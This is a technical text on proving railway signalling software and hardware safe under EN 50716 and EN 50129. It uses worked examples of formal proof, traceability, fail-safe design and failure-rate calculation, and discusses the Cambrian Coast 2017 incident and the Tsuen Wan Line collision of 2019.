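The designer, verifier and validator usually read the same specification, and they may have trained in the same company. If the specification omits a case, all three can miss it. Having separate people in these roles works best against one person's slips and misreadings, and much less well against an assumption that the whole trade shares.

### Tools that can introduce or hide a fault

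Engineers rely on software tools for much of this work, and these tools can have faults. EN 50716 divides tools into three classes according to the harm their faults could do.

| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the program, because the tool's output does not contribute to it | Text editor, document storage |
| T2 | Leave a mistake undiscovered, but not create one | Static analyser, test coverage meter |
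| T3 | Put a mistake into the program or its data | Compiler, code generator |

The supplier must provide more evidence for tools in higher classes. A T1 tool needs very little. For a T2 or T3 tool, the supplier has to justify the choice, identify how the tool could fail and say what would reveal the failure. For a T3 tool, the supplier must also provide evidence that the output is right or that other checks will catch a wrong output. For a compiler, this evidence might be a long record of use with the same settings, a set of validation tests or a comparison with the output of a different compiler. EN 50129 has separate rules for tools used to develop the electronic system.

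A tool's class alone does not show how much depends on the tool. SafeCap fits the description of T2 because it checks interlocking programs but does not write any part of them. A fault it misses does little harm if engineers check the same program by hand afterwards. Suppliers who use SafeCap instead of a manual check lose a chance to catch its mistakes, which is a good reason for it to have its own safety case.

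### A formal proof for a driverless metro

Formal proof is among the most demanding techniques in the software tables. Engineers state a property of the program mathematically and prove that the program always has it. The best-known railway example is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998. Its supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial.

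In B, engineers first write an abstract model that describes what the software must do but not how. The model has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a condition that must always be true. For every operation, a tool generates a proof obligation to show that if the invariant is true before the operation, it is also true afterwards. The engineers then refine the model in steps, replacing its abstract parts with data and instructions that a computer can handle. Each step creates further obligations to show that the more detailed version does nothing the abstract one rules out. The last version is close to ordinary code, and a translator converts it into a programming language.

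A much simplified model, invented here for the junction example, shows how the method finds a mistake. Let O be the set of occupied sections and A the set of sections that some train has permission to enter. The hazard was "train authorised into an occupied section", so the invariant is that the two sets have no member in common:

A ∩ O = ∅

The first operation gives a train permission to enter section s. It may run only if s is not in O, and it adds s to A. The obligation is to prove that

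if A ∩ O = ∅ and s ∉ O, then (A ∪ {s}) ∩ O = ∅.

This is true because neither the old members of A nor the new member s is in O. If the designer forgets the condition that s must be free, the proof fails.

The second operation records that a train has entered section s, and adds s to O. The obligation is now to prove that A ∩ (O ∪ {s}) = ∅, and the proof fails whenever s is in A. That is the normal case, since a train should enter only with permission. The model would leave the permission in force after the first train had used it, and a second train could follow. To repair the model, the designer removes s from A in the same operation. The obligation then becomes

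(A − {s}) ∩ (O ∪ {s}) = ∅,

which follows from the original invariant.

A test could also have found this mistake, if someone had thought of sending a second train. The proof does not depend on that, because it covers every section and every order of events that the model allows. A real line has far too many of these combinations to test them all.

The Paris software was much bigger. Abrial's *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) gives its size as 115,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. The models generated 27,800 proof obligations. A program proved about 92% of them automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest, some 2,250 proofs, in about seven person-months. The proofs replaced tests of individual program units, but the project kept the tests of the whole system. Behm, Benoit and colleagues reported in *Météor* (1999) that neither those tests nor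 the first months of service revealed an error in the proved software.

This evidence is impressive, but it comes from the people who built the system and used the method. It covers only the program, not the whole metro. The proof also relied on several assumptions that the project had to show were true in other ways.

The model has to match the railway. In the junction model, O is a set in a computer's memory, so if train detection reports an occupied section as clear, the invariant remains true while two trains share a section. Data about the line also has to match. A program can be correct for every gradient within a stated range and still brake too late because someone entered the wrong gradient, so engineers have to check such data against the actual track.

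The proof also applies only to the B model, so a fault in the translator or the compiler, both T3 tools, could still produce a wrong program. If the prover accepts a false proof, a mistake remains hidden. A proof in B does not show that the computer will respond in time. On Line 14, the software ran on a coded processor, which carries a check value with each piece of safety-related data. If the hardware or the compiler corrupts a calculation, the check value will almost certainly be wrong, and the system can stop the train.

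Finally, the property may be wrong or insufficient. The junction invariant does not mention points, so a program could satisfy it and still send a train over points that are moving. A prover cannot detect that a requirement is missing. For SafeCap, *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* treats the adequacy of the properties separately from the safety of the tool. The developers use an explicit risk assessment for the tool, and justify each property by tracing it to an established signalling principle. They can then add properties for a railway with different principles without reopening the tool's safety case.

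## Tracing a safety requirement to its evidence

A proof or a test supports a safety claim only if someone can show which requirement it checks and which hazard that requirement controls. On a SIL 4 project, this information is spread over thousands of pages written by different people, often in different companies. Suppliers therefore record links from each hazard to the requirement that controls it, then to the design, and then to the test results. EN 50716 calls this traceability and requires it through all phases of software development.

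### One requirement, link by link

This example uses an invented control centre that radios trains permission to move and the speed limits for the track ahead. When engineers find a weak bridge, the signaller enters a temporary speed restriction, and the control centre has to send it to trains. The table traces one requirement from the hazard log (the project's record of hazards and how it deals with them) to the validation report.

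| Link | Identifier and version | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log entry | HZ-014, issue 6 | Train runs too fast because it has not received a speed restriction | Controlled by SR-031 |
| Safety requirement | SR-031, issue 4 | A speed restriction in force shall be sent to every train entering the section (SIL 4) | Agreed with the railway |
| System architecture | SA-03, issue 5 | The control centre stores restrictions and adds them to each permission to move | Verified |
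| Hardware requirement | HR-052, issue 2 | The memory keeps the restrictions when the computer restarts | Passed on test bench |
| Software requirement | SW-118, issue 5 | Each permission contains every restriction in force on the track it covers | Verified |
| Module design | MD-22, issue 3 | Compare the start and end of each restriction with those of the permission | Verified |
| Code | Module RESTRICT, revision 88, in build 4.2 | Carries out MD-22 | Reviewed |
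| Test case | TC-204, issue 2 | Enter three restrictions, send in a train from each end, check the messages | Approved |
| Test result | TR-204, run on build 4.1 | All messages correct | Passed |
| Validation report | VR-09, issue 1, for build 4.2 | SR-031 met, on the evidence of TR-204 | Accepted |

One safety requirement usually leads to several others, so the structure is more like a tree. SR-031 also needs a software requirement for restarts, which could be SW-119: "after a restart, send no permission to move until the stored restrictions have been checked". SW-119 needs its own design, code and tests.

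EN 50716 sets rules that help make such a chain usable. Every document needs a unique reference number and a defined relationship to the others. It must carry over all the applicable requirements of the document above it without contradicting them. Each item must also have the same name in every document. If the architects write "restriction store" and the programmers write "speed table", a reader can't tell whether they mean the same thing.

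A complete chain can still start from a poor requirement. SR-031 covers trains *entering* the section. If the signaller imposes a restriction while a train is already inside, the control centre can ignore that train and still meet SR-031, and every later link in the chain would be correct. To find the gap, someone has to go back to HZ-014 and ask whether SR-031 is enough to control the hazard.

### Forwards and backwards

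Engineers follow the chain forwards, from requirement to evidence, to find requirements that nobody has fulfilled or tested. If SW-119 has a design and code but no test case, the supplier has no test evidence that the control centre behaves correctly after a restart.

Tracing backwards from the code to the requirements reveals functions that no requirement covers. Suppose the code contains a command that deletes all restrictions at once. A programmer added it to save time during factory tests and forgot to remove it. The software can meet every requirement and pass every test with this command in place, so tracing forwards will not find it. The hazard analysts never considered it either, because it was not in any of the documents they worked from.

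For this reason, EN 50716 requires a supplier to show that anything it can't adequately trace has "no bearing upon the safety or integrity of the system". The supplier could show this for an unused text label but not for the delete command, so it would have to remove the command or specify it properly and analyse its hazards. Backward tracing requires knowing what each piece of code is for, which is rarely possible for the individual parameters of a trained network.

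Suppliers sometimes establish traceability links late, for example when they reuse older software or turn a prototype into a product. EN 50716 permits this if they finish the links before verification and validation, and show that these checks are as effective as they would have been with traceability from the start. Suppliers may be tempted to write requirements that match what the code already does. The delete command would then have a requirement and no longer stand out.

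### What a missing link looks like

Projects usually keep the links in a traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement. O'Sullivan strongly recommends a single "safety and compliance matrix" that follows the Irish regulator's list of subsystems, with the hazard record in the same order, so that an assessor can more easily check whether anything is missing.

Part of the matrix for the invented control centre might look like this:

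| Software requirement | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW-118: include restrictions in each permission | TC-204 | Passed |
| SW-119: check restrictions after a restart | – | – |
| SW-120: show the signaller the restrictions that trains are receiving | TC-204 | Passed |

A simple program can find the empty cell in the row for SW-119. The fault in the last row is harder to see. TC-204 checks the messages to trains but not the signaller's screen, so it would pass even if the screen were blank. An assessor will discover this only by reading the test case and checking whether the test could fail if the system violated the requirement.

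Assessors don't have time to read every chain this closely, so they take samples. They pick a requirement, ask for each document along its chain and read them in order. The clause on assessment in EN 50716 does not mention sampling, but it makes sampling possible by giving the assessor access to all project documentation and the right to witness tests and to ask for more verification and validation.

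A random sample is more likely to reveal widespread mistakes than an isolated one. Suppose an assessor reads 60 of 400 chains, chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 are faulty, the assessor has about a 96% chance of picking at least one, but if only one is faulty, the chance is 15%. Assessors can improve their chances by choosing requirements that changed late, passed from one company to another or depend on a person noticing something, because mistakes are more likely there. When they find a faulty chain, it makes sense to ask the supplier to recheck similar ones as well as repair it.

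### Evidence belongs to a version

The first table contains a different kind of fault. The test ran on build 4.1 of the software, but the validation report uses the result as evidence for build 4.2.

This may be harmless if the two builds differ only in the colour of a warning. But suppose a programmer changed build 4.2 to round distances to the nearest 100 metres. The software would now treat a restriction that starts at 4,960 metres as starting at 5,000 metres. A train with permission to run up to 5,000 metres would no longer receive the restriction, and could cover the first 40 metres of restricted track at full speed. TR-204 cannot reveal this error, because build 4.1 did not round distances.

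Configuration management records which versions belong together and controls changes to them. EN 50716 requires a test report to identify the hardware, the software, the test equipment and its calibration, and the version of the test specification. The validation report must state the exact software baseline, including the source code, executable files, configuration files, installation scripts and documents. The supplier also has to control the versions of the compilers, other tools and test files, so that someone can reproduce the build years later. The links between requirements, design and tests need version control too, because a traceability matrix that is correct for build 4.1 can be wrong for build 4.2.

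Before anyone makes a change, the supplier must analyse its effects and state which verification, validation and assessment must be repeated. For build 4.2, the supplier should have found that RESTRICT uses the rounded distances and stated that TC-204 had to be rerun. If the change had not affected RESTRICT, the supplier could have kept the old result and recorded why. The supplier must also analyse changes in combination, since ten small changes may together justify a complete retest even if none would alone.

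O'Sullivan asks projects to keep the documentation for at least the system's service life plus five years, partly so that accident investigators can use it.

### The Cambrian Coast line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System since 2011. The lines have no trackside signals. A computer at the Machynlleth control centre, called the radio block centre, sends trains their permission to move and their speed limits, which the driver reads on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate system called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi STS, supplied the equipment.

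The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reported in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) that the radio block centre restarted itself shortly after 23:00 on 19 October 2017. It was programmed to restart when it detected conflicting permissions to move, and was doing so ten to twelve times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed restrictions, because the radio block centre kept them in volatile memory. GEST was supposed to reload them.

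This time it did not, and the radio block centre had none of the seven restrictions on the coast line. All seven were there to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train. The signallers' procedure was to compare their screen with a printed list before unlocking the system, but the screen still showed every restriction as loaded, so this check could not have revealed the fault. Normal working resumed at about 23:19.

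Four trains ran over the line the next morning without the restrictions, but there was no accident. The first three drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02, the fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber, on the approach to a level crossing. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on the cab screen, and a technician found that no train was receiving any temporary restrictions.

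The cause was in a part of the GEST software that RAIB calls the Operation thread. This thread sent restrictions to the radio block centre and processed the centre's replies for the signallers' screen, so both functions failed when it stopped. The screen received only changes, so without the thread it went on showing the data from before the restart. Nothing monitored the Operation thread itself. The alarms for a broken connection did not activate because two other threads kept exchanging messages with the screen and the radio block centre every half second.

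According to RAIB, the thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not be certain, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while restoring the service. They had no instructions on which data to save first.

### Where the Cambrian chain failed

The European specification required SIL 4 for protection against excessive speed and made no exception for temporary restrictions, but GEST was designed only to SIL 2. Ansaldo's designers intended the signallers' check to make up for the shortfall. That check could work only if the screen showed what the radio block centre actually held, even if the reload had gone wrong, so the screen and the reload had to be independent.

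Nobody wrote down a requirement that the two functions use separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software from them. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know this separation was needed.

RAIB also found that one of the three system requirements for keeping the screen up to date had no counterpart in the software requirements. A forward check should have caught this, but that might not have prevented the failure, since under another software requirement the screen already had to constantly show the restrictions as sent by the radio block centre. The more important omission was the need for separate paths, which a traceability check could not have found because there was no requirement to trace.

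The hazard log covered the danger that GEST might fail to apply restrictions or to display them correctly, and the analysts set a safety requirement that the displayed data must always agree with the data in the radio block centre. They did not notice that one software fault could both stop the reload and hide the failure from the signallers, and RAIB could not establish why.

That safety requirement had a test, number 27 in the validation report, so its row in a matrix would have looked complete. But RAIB found that the test could not show that the requirement was met, and did not check whether signallers would be warned if the software failed. The row for SW-120 has the same fault. Testing alone might not have been enough, so RAIB also looked for a theoretical analysis of how the display could fail, but Ansaldo could not provide one.

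Another gap in the safety case was that GEST had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo argued that the Cambrian version was based on the version for a new French high-speed line, which was still in development, and analysed only the differences. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, noticed it had seen no full assessment of the French baseline, and raised this as an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and supplied an SNCF review of the whole signalling system. The assessor accepted the review and closed the observation.

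After that review, Ansaldo changed the French radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which retains its contents through a restart. Ansaldo mainly wanted to spare track maintenance staff from confirming the restrictions after each restart, but the change also removed the danger. The Cambrian lines kept the old arrangement. The assessor and Network Rail, which owned the lines, did not know about the French change. Ansaldo considered a similar change in Wales unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

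Hitachi told RAIB that a product safety case would not have been possible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or something equivalent, would probably have exposed the weakness. This seems plausible but not certain. A product safety case would have had to state what GEST could be relied on to do after a restart, which the documents used in its place never did. But the same engineers, who believed the screen was reliable, would probably have written the safety case.

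Hitachi has since added non-volatile memory to the Cambrian radio block centre to store the restrictions, and Network Rail has used the new arrangement since May 2022. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the rail regulator (the Office of Rail and Road) to RAIB, Stewart (2024) reports that tests showed the 2017 failure could no longer occur. Those tests were not a significant part of the claim for the software's integrity, which rests on compliance with the EN standards, as checked by independent assessors. This is consistent with how the standards treat systematic faults, but Ansaldo's original development was also supposed to follow them, so the strength of the claim depends heavily on how closely the assessors read the evidence this time.

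RAIB had also recommended that Network Rail define its role as the client more clearly, including what traceability and configuration management it expects from suppliers. Stewart's 2023 letter of the same title describes the resulting British standard for clients who buy high-integrity software. The standard consists mostly of practices that projects should already have been following.

### Recording the argument as well as the links

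A traceability matrix links each test to a requirement, but it doesn't record why passing the test is enough to show that the requirement is met. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, shows that reasoning as a diagram. A *goal* is a claim about the system. A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A *solution* points to evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols mark the *context* in which a claim applies, the *assumptions* behind it and the *justification* for choosing a strategy. The author keeps breaking goals down until each one is supported by evidence or marked as unfinished.

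For the Cambrian restart, an argument of this kind could have looked like this (the wording is invented):

- Goal: after a restart, no train runs without the restrictions in force.
  - Context: GEST at SIL 2, in the version installed at Machynlleth.
  - Strategy: show that GEST reloads the restrictions, and that signallers will notice if it does not.
    - Goal: GEST reloads the restrictions correctly. Solution: reload tests.
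    - Goal: signallers notice a wrong or missing reload. Solution: test 27 and the operating instructions.
  - Assumption: no single fault can affect both the reload and the screen.

The assumption has no evidence supporting it, and a reviewer would have good reason to ask for some. The assumption would appear in a matrix only if someone had already turned it into a requirement. The diagram also makes it easier to see that test 27 has to support a claim about what signallers will notice, which is a reason to read the test itself.

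An argument set out in a diagram can still be unsound. The diagram's author is usually the supplier, who wants the system accepted and may choose only the evidence that helps. An author who has not thought of a shared fault will leave the assumption out, and the diagram will still look complete. Diagrams also become hard to read as they grow, whereas a computer can search a matrix of several thousand rows for blanks in seconds. A sensible approach is therefore to use a matrix to check that nothing is missing, and to write out the argument for the few claims that depend on several safeguards working together.

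Stating assumptions matters more than the choice of notation. Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, told RAIB that its assessors now check that the system definition states the assumptions on which safety depends. They also look for evidence that the supplier has implemented every safety requirement associated with a hazard.

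## Showing that faults lead to a safe state

The safety case for the Cambrian lines depended on an unwritten assumption that no single fault could both stop the reload and freeze the signallers' screen. A supplier has to prove assumptions like this in the third section of the technical safety report, which covers the effects of faults. There, the supplier goes through each fault the hardware could develop and shows that the system stays in a safe state afterwards or reaches one soon enough.

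Annex B of EN 50129 contains the detailed requirements. The 2026 edition presents them roughly in the order of the argument: effects of single faults, independence of items, detection, action after detection, effects of multiple faults, and defence against systematic faults.

### How each part can fail

The analysis must start from a list of possible faults. Annex C helps provide one, with 16 tables covering components from resistors and capacitors to fuses, lamps and batteries. Because the list is shared, a supplier can't easily leave out an inconvenient failure.

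In the invented junction example, a transistor in the signal output could short and light the proceed signal. Suppose the supplier adds a current sensor and a separate monitor, which opens a cut-off switch if current reaches the lamp without a command. Part of the fault analysis might look like this:

| Fault | Immediate effect | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fails open | Proceed lamp stays dark | The sensor reads no current after a command |
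| Transistor shorts | Proceed lamp lights without a command | The monitor sees the current and opens the switch |
| Sensor sticks at "no current" | None while the signal is at red | The next proceed command, or a test |
| Cut-off switch sticks closed | None | Only a test that opens the switch |

The last two faults have no immediate effect, but after either of them a shorted transistor would leave the proceed lamp lit. An engineer who considered each fault only on its own would judge these two harmless.

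Sometimes a supplier can argue that a failure will not happen. Annex C has a procedure for components with "inherent physical properties", meaning that their construction rules out certain failures. The supplier must base the argument on physics or construction, because a failure that nobody has seen yet may just be rare.

Integrated circuits need a different procedure because no one can list every defect in a chip with millions of transistors. In the 2024 draft of the standard, CENELEC defines a "DC fault model" that includes signals stuck at one value, open connections, and short circuits between signal lines or between any two pins of a chip. These are lasting electrical defects, so the model doesn't cover a memory bit that flips once and then works normally. A cautious designer therefore assumes that a processor can output anything and checks it from outside. The table for sensors excludes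 any with internal electronics, so the supplier must analyse a modern radar or camera by other means.

### Three fail-safe designs

A supplier can make a function fail-safe in three ways. CENELEC's *Application Guide for EN 50129* (2009), which the committee withdrew in 2018, gives separate threats and countermeasures for each.

*Inherent* fail-safety uses a single item that has no credible dangerous failure. The usual example is the traditional signalling relay, which drops when the current stops. Its makers choose contact materials that will not weld together. The evidence consists of drawings, materials and tests. This argument works for simple devices but not for a microprocessor.

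With *composite* fail-safety, at least two items carry out the function, and the system allows a train to move only if they agree. Two computers could run the junction's route logic, and the signal would clear only when both command it. A faulty computer could then hold the signal at red but could not clear it alone. Suppliers often install three computers and require any two to agree, so that trains can keep running after one fails.

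In a *reactive* design, one item carries out the function and a second mechanism forces a safe state if the first goes wrong. The signal output with its current monitor is reactive. According to *System Design Approach*, a design guide from the chip maker Microchip, the monitoring subsystem can be less powerful than the main one. It only has to act within the process safety time, which is how long a wrong output can last before the equipment under control becomes dangerous.

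The time allowed for detecting a fault therefore depends on whether the design is composite or reactive. One faulty computer in a composite pair causes no dangerous output, so the fault must be found before the other computer also fails, which may allow hours. In a reactive design, the wrong output goes straight to the railway. If the monitor turns off a false proceed signal in a fifth of a second, a driver might see a flicker. If it takes ten seconds, a train at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres and may already have passed the signal.

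A reactive design also needs a monitor that detects nearly every dangerous fault. The transistor's short-circuit rate is ten times the TFFR of the signal output, so the monitor would have to detect nine out of ten shorts even if nothing else in the circuit could fail dangerously.

### Reaching the safe state and staying there

Negation means enforcing a safe state after detecting a hazardous fault. The faulty unit can't be trusted to do this, because the fault that corrupted its output may also have disabled its shutdown routine. Each computer in a composite pair can therefore usually cut power to the output by itself, and the monitor in a reactive design needs a switch that the main unit cannot override.

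The system must then stay in the safe state. Suppose a loose connection makes one computer disagree with the other for a second every few minutes. If the system resumed by itself whenever they agreed again, it could run for weeks with a known fault, and a second fault might then cause harm. In Microchip's description of a composite design, the second subsystem permanently disconnects the output if the fault persists. Trains must then wait for a technician, so designers are tempted to automate the recovery.

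Recovery needs its own analysis. On the Cambrian lines, the restart was a reasonable reaction, and the danger began only when normal working resumed.

### The failure rate of two channels

For a composite pair, the supplier can calculate how often both channels will be faulty at once. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the rates at which channels 1 and 2 develop dangerous faults. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times from a fault in each channel until the system reaches a safe state, which is the detection time plus the negation time.

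Channel 1 develops faults at the rate λ₁. After each one, there is a period T₁ in which a fault in channel 2 would be dangerous. The probability of such a fault is about λ₂·T₁, as long as this number is small. Double faults that begin in channel 1 therefore occur at a rate of λ₁·λ₂·T₁. By the same reasoning, those that begin in channel 2 occur at a rate of λ₁·λ₂·T₂. The total is

λ₁·λ₂·(T₁ + T₂).

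Multiplying two rates by a time gives a rate again, so this formula avoids the "per hour squared" mistake.

EN 50129 recommends a formula for two-channel interlockings that uses the same quantities, where T is called the "safe-down time". Its results usually match those from reliability block diagrams, a separate calculation method. The results differ when T is of the same order as the average time to a channel's first failure, which can happen if equipment is in storage for years or a fault goes unnoticed.

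Suppose that each channel develops dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years, and that T is the same for both.

| Time from fault to safe state | Rate of double faults per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Far below the SIL 4 limit |
| 24 hours | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | Inside the SIL 4 band |
| 50 hours | 10⁻⁸ | At the limit between SIL 4 and SIL 3 |
| 168 hours | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | Inside the SIL 3 band |

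A daily test would keep the pair within SIL 4, but a weekly test would not. The supplier must also compare the result with the function's own TFFR. The route logic in the junction example has a TFFR of 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the daily test's result of 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ is too high even though it is within the SIL 4 band. The test interval T would have to be 20 hours or less.

The calculation is pessimistic in some respects. With a test every 24 hours, a fault goes undetected for 12 hours on average, and using that average would halve the calculated rate. The formula also counts every double fault as dangerous, although two computers with unrelated faults would often give different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect.

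It is optimistic about detection because it assumes the test finds every fault. Suppose the test misses 1% of faults and the supplier replaces the equipment after ten years. A missed fault then remains for years, and any later fault in the other channel leaves both channels faulty. Averaged over the ten years, this adds about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 15 times the figure for daily tests, so the share of faults the tests miss can matter more than how often they run.

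In the 2026 edition, Annex B, which is mandatory, therefore includes a table of ways to find faults in integrated circuits through periodic tests during operation. The 2003 edition included a similar table, but only as examples in an informative annex.

### When both channels fail together

The formula applies only if the channels fail independently. They do not in a common cause failure, where a single cause makes both fail. Engineers often estimate the rate of these failures with the β-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that also affects the other channel.

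If β is 1% in the example, both channels fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is about 20 times the rate of independent double faults with daily tests, and three times the rate with weekly tests. This puts the pair in the SIL 2 band. More frequent tests won't reduce this rate, because there is no gap between the first failure and the second.

For the pair to stay within SIL 4 with daily tests, no more than about one in 1,900 failures (0.05%) could have a cause shared by both channels. This would be nearly impossible to demonstrate from experience, because channels of this kind would need about 20,000 years of combined operation to produce 1,900 failures, and a single shared failure among them would still be weak evidence of the true rate.

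Shared causes matter most for computers that compare their results many times a second. In the table above, the risk from independent double faults is almost zero when T is one second, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β from features of the design. The result is mostly a structured judgement, and a supplier who wants a low β can usually find reasons for one, so treating the estimate as a measurement would be misleading.

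### Arguing that channels are independent

The supplier needs to explain, for each possible cause, why the channels will not fail together. The 2003 edition treats functions as independent only if no random or systematic failure can disturb more than one of them. It also has guidance on physical independence from influences inside and outside the equipment. Annex B of the 2026 edition has special provisions on independence for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

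In practice, an engineer lists everything that the channels share and asks what would happen if it failed. For the two route logic computers, the list might begin with these items:

- **Power supply.** If it stops, both computers stop and the signals go to red. If its voltage drifts, both might calculate wrongly, so each computer needs its own regulator and a voltage monitor that can shut it down.
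- **Clock.** If the computers share a clock that runs at half speed, both will wait four seconds instead of two for a missing train detection report, and they will agree perfectly. A timer with its own oscillator can reveal the error.
- **Wiring.** A short circuit could carry a high voltage from one computer to the other. Double insulation can prevent this, and in CENELEC's 2024 draft someone must be able to test or analyse each of its two layers separately.
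- **Data.** If one computer copies its memory to the other, it may copy a corrupted value too. Each should take its own readings from the track, or check what it receives.

The clock is the most instructive entry because duplicating the computers makes the fault harder to see. A maintenance engineer would find that both computers are healthy and their outputs match.

The argument covers only the common causes of failure that someone has listed. Reviewers can compare the list with the circuit diagrams, cable routes and maintenance procedures, but they can't establish that it is complete. The maintenance procedures matter because a technician setting both channels with the same faulty instrument is also a common cause.

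### What diversity can and cannot show

Diversity means achieving the same objective in two or more different ways, and CENELEC describes it as a defence against common cause failures. The systems can differ physically, for example by using processors from different makers, or similar systems can work in different ways. For example, one train detector might count axles at each end of a section while another checks for an electrical connection through the wheels.

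This can make specific shared faults much less likely. A design error in one maker's processor should not affect another maker's processor, and two different compilers are unlikely to introduce the same mistake. To support such a claim, a supplier can list the known threats and show which difference defends against each one.

Showing that two different programs fail independently is much harder. Suppose two teams write the route logic, and each program gives a wrong answer in one situation out of 10,000. If the programs failed independently, both would be wrong in one situation out of 100 million. But programmers tend to find the same situations difficult. If all the errors fall within the hardest 1% of situations, each program is wrong in one out of 100 of those. Even if the programs fail independently within this group, both will be wrong in one situation out of a million overall, which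 is 100 times as often as if they failed independently across all situations.

A mistake in a shared specification is worse still, since two competent teams will both implement it, whatever programming languages they use.

Diverse programs can also disagree when neither is wrong. One may calculate a permitted speed of 79.6 km/h and the other 80.1 km/h because they round differently. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, which can hide a real fault if it is too wide and stop trains unnecessarily if it is too narrow. Diversity is useful as one measure against named causes of failure, but it doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates of the two programs.

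### SIL 4 functions on commercial processors

Commercial processors offer more computing power than most hardware designed for signalling. However, a railway supplier seldom has full access to a processor's design, and the manufacturer may change it at short notice.

EN 50129 permits general-purpose equipment within the limits of its clause on pre-existing items. The 2003 edition required a supplier to show either that safety did not depend on such equipment or that the equipment was dependable enough for its safety-related functions. Modern SIL 4 platforms usually combine the two approaches, with the processor doing the calculation and a smaller mechanism outside it catching the errors.

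One method is to run the function on two processors and compare the results. Engineers have built SIL 4 functions this way from pairs of industrial safety controllers. The supplier still has to deal with causes that could make both controllers fail and show that the comparison works. The examples in CENELEC's 2009 guide use identical large chips for a composite design and different ones for a reactive design. Identical chips produce outputs that are easier to compare, but in a reactive design, a monitor of the same type as the main processor could share its defects.

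The other main method is coded execution, which Line 14 of the Paris metro used in its coded processor. Every value carries a code that a correct calculation preserves. In a simplified version, the designer chooses a key, here 97, and gives each variable a signature. Variable x has the signature 11 and variable y has 30. The computer stores each value as 97 times the value plus the signature:

- x = 3 becomes 97 × 3 + 11 = 302
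- y = 5 becomes 97 × 5 + 30 = 515

Adding the coded values gives 817, which is 97 × 8 + 41. The answer is 8, and the remainder of 41 is correct because it equals the sum of the two signatures. If a fault makes the processor fetch the wrong variable, z = 6 with signature 52, the coded value is 634 and the sum is 936, or 97 × 9 + 63. The remainder is now 63 instead of 41, so the checker cuts off the output. Subtracting instead of adding would also give a wrong remainder, 19.

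A randomly corrupted value has about one chance in 97 of passing this check. With a key of around four billion, the chance is about one in four billion. Real codes also include a time stamp, so the checker can reject an old value that was correct a second ago.

With coded execution, the supplier does not need a complete list of the processor's failure modes, which is a considerable advantage with a commercial chip. It does need to show that faults are unlikely to produce valid codes systematically, and that the checker and its cut-off switch are fail-safe. The extra arithmetic slows the program. Coded execution does not protect against a mistake in the program's logic, because the computer will carry out the wrong instruction and encode the result correctly.

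A SIL 4 certificate for such a platform applies only under stated conditions. If one condition is a test every 24 hours, a user who tests weekly increases T in the failure calculation.

### The Tsuen Wan Line collision, March 2019

In Hong Kong, a measure against common cause failures led to a collision between two empty trains near Central station on the Tsuen Wan Line, during a night-time exercise with a new signalling system. The metro operator, MTR, had ordered the system for seven lines from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales.

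Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated the accident. Its *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) describes three computers that could control the trains in each area. Computer A was normally in charge. Computer B stayed synchronised with it and could take over at once. Computer C was a "warm standby" that received only some of the data and took over if both A and B failed. MTR had asked for the warm standby so that the system would meet strict availability targets, and none of the supplier's existing products had one.

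According to a report by MTR's investigation panel, attached to the Legislative Council's briefing paper on the accident, *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), all three computers had the same hardware and software, and a plug set the role of each. The designers kept computer C physically independent by putting it in a different station with a separate power supply. But until June 2017, C received the same data as B, so corrupted data that made A and B fail could have made C fail as well.

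In July 2017, the joint venture changed the software to stop sending C certain data, including the conflict-zone data, which the system uses to keep two trains from entering crossing tracks at the same time. C was supposed to rebuild these data from trackside equipment and its own database when it took charge, but because of a programming error, the routine that did this never ran.

On 18 March 2019, staff switched off A and B at about 02:34 to practise for a double failure. C took over, cancelled all routes and stopped the trains, as intended. Controllers then restarted the trains one by one. At about 02:44, C set conflicting routes over the crossover outside Central. A train entering the station at 19 km/h hit another that was leaving at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop button, but too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and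 left the same day.

MTR's panel identified three errors in the software change. The joint venture had not recorded in its development documents that C would no longer receive conflict-zone data. The programmers had made the mistake in the rebuilding routine. And nothing prevented C from taking charge without the data.

An analysis of the effects of faults should have caught the last error most directly. All the trains were standing still after the changeover, so if C had checked for the conflict-zone data and issued no routes without them, the programming error would have caused a delay instead of a collision.

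The missing record helps to explain why so many checks failed. The design documents listed other data that C would not receive, but not the conflict-zone data, so the people who planned the tests and the risk assessment had no stated requirement to examine. The joint venture also did not repeat on C the simulations that the common software had passed on A and B, even though C ran the same software without data that A and B always had.

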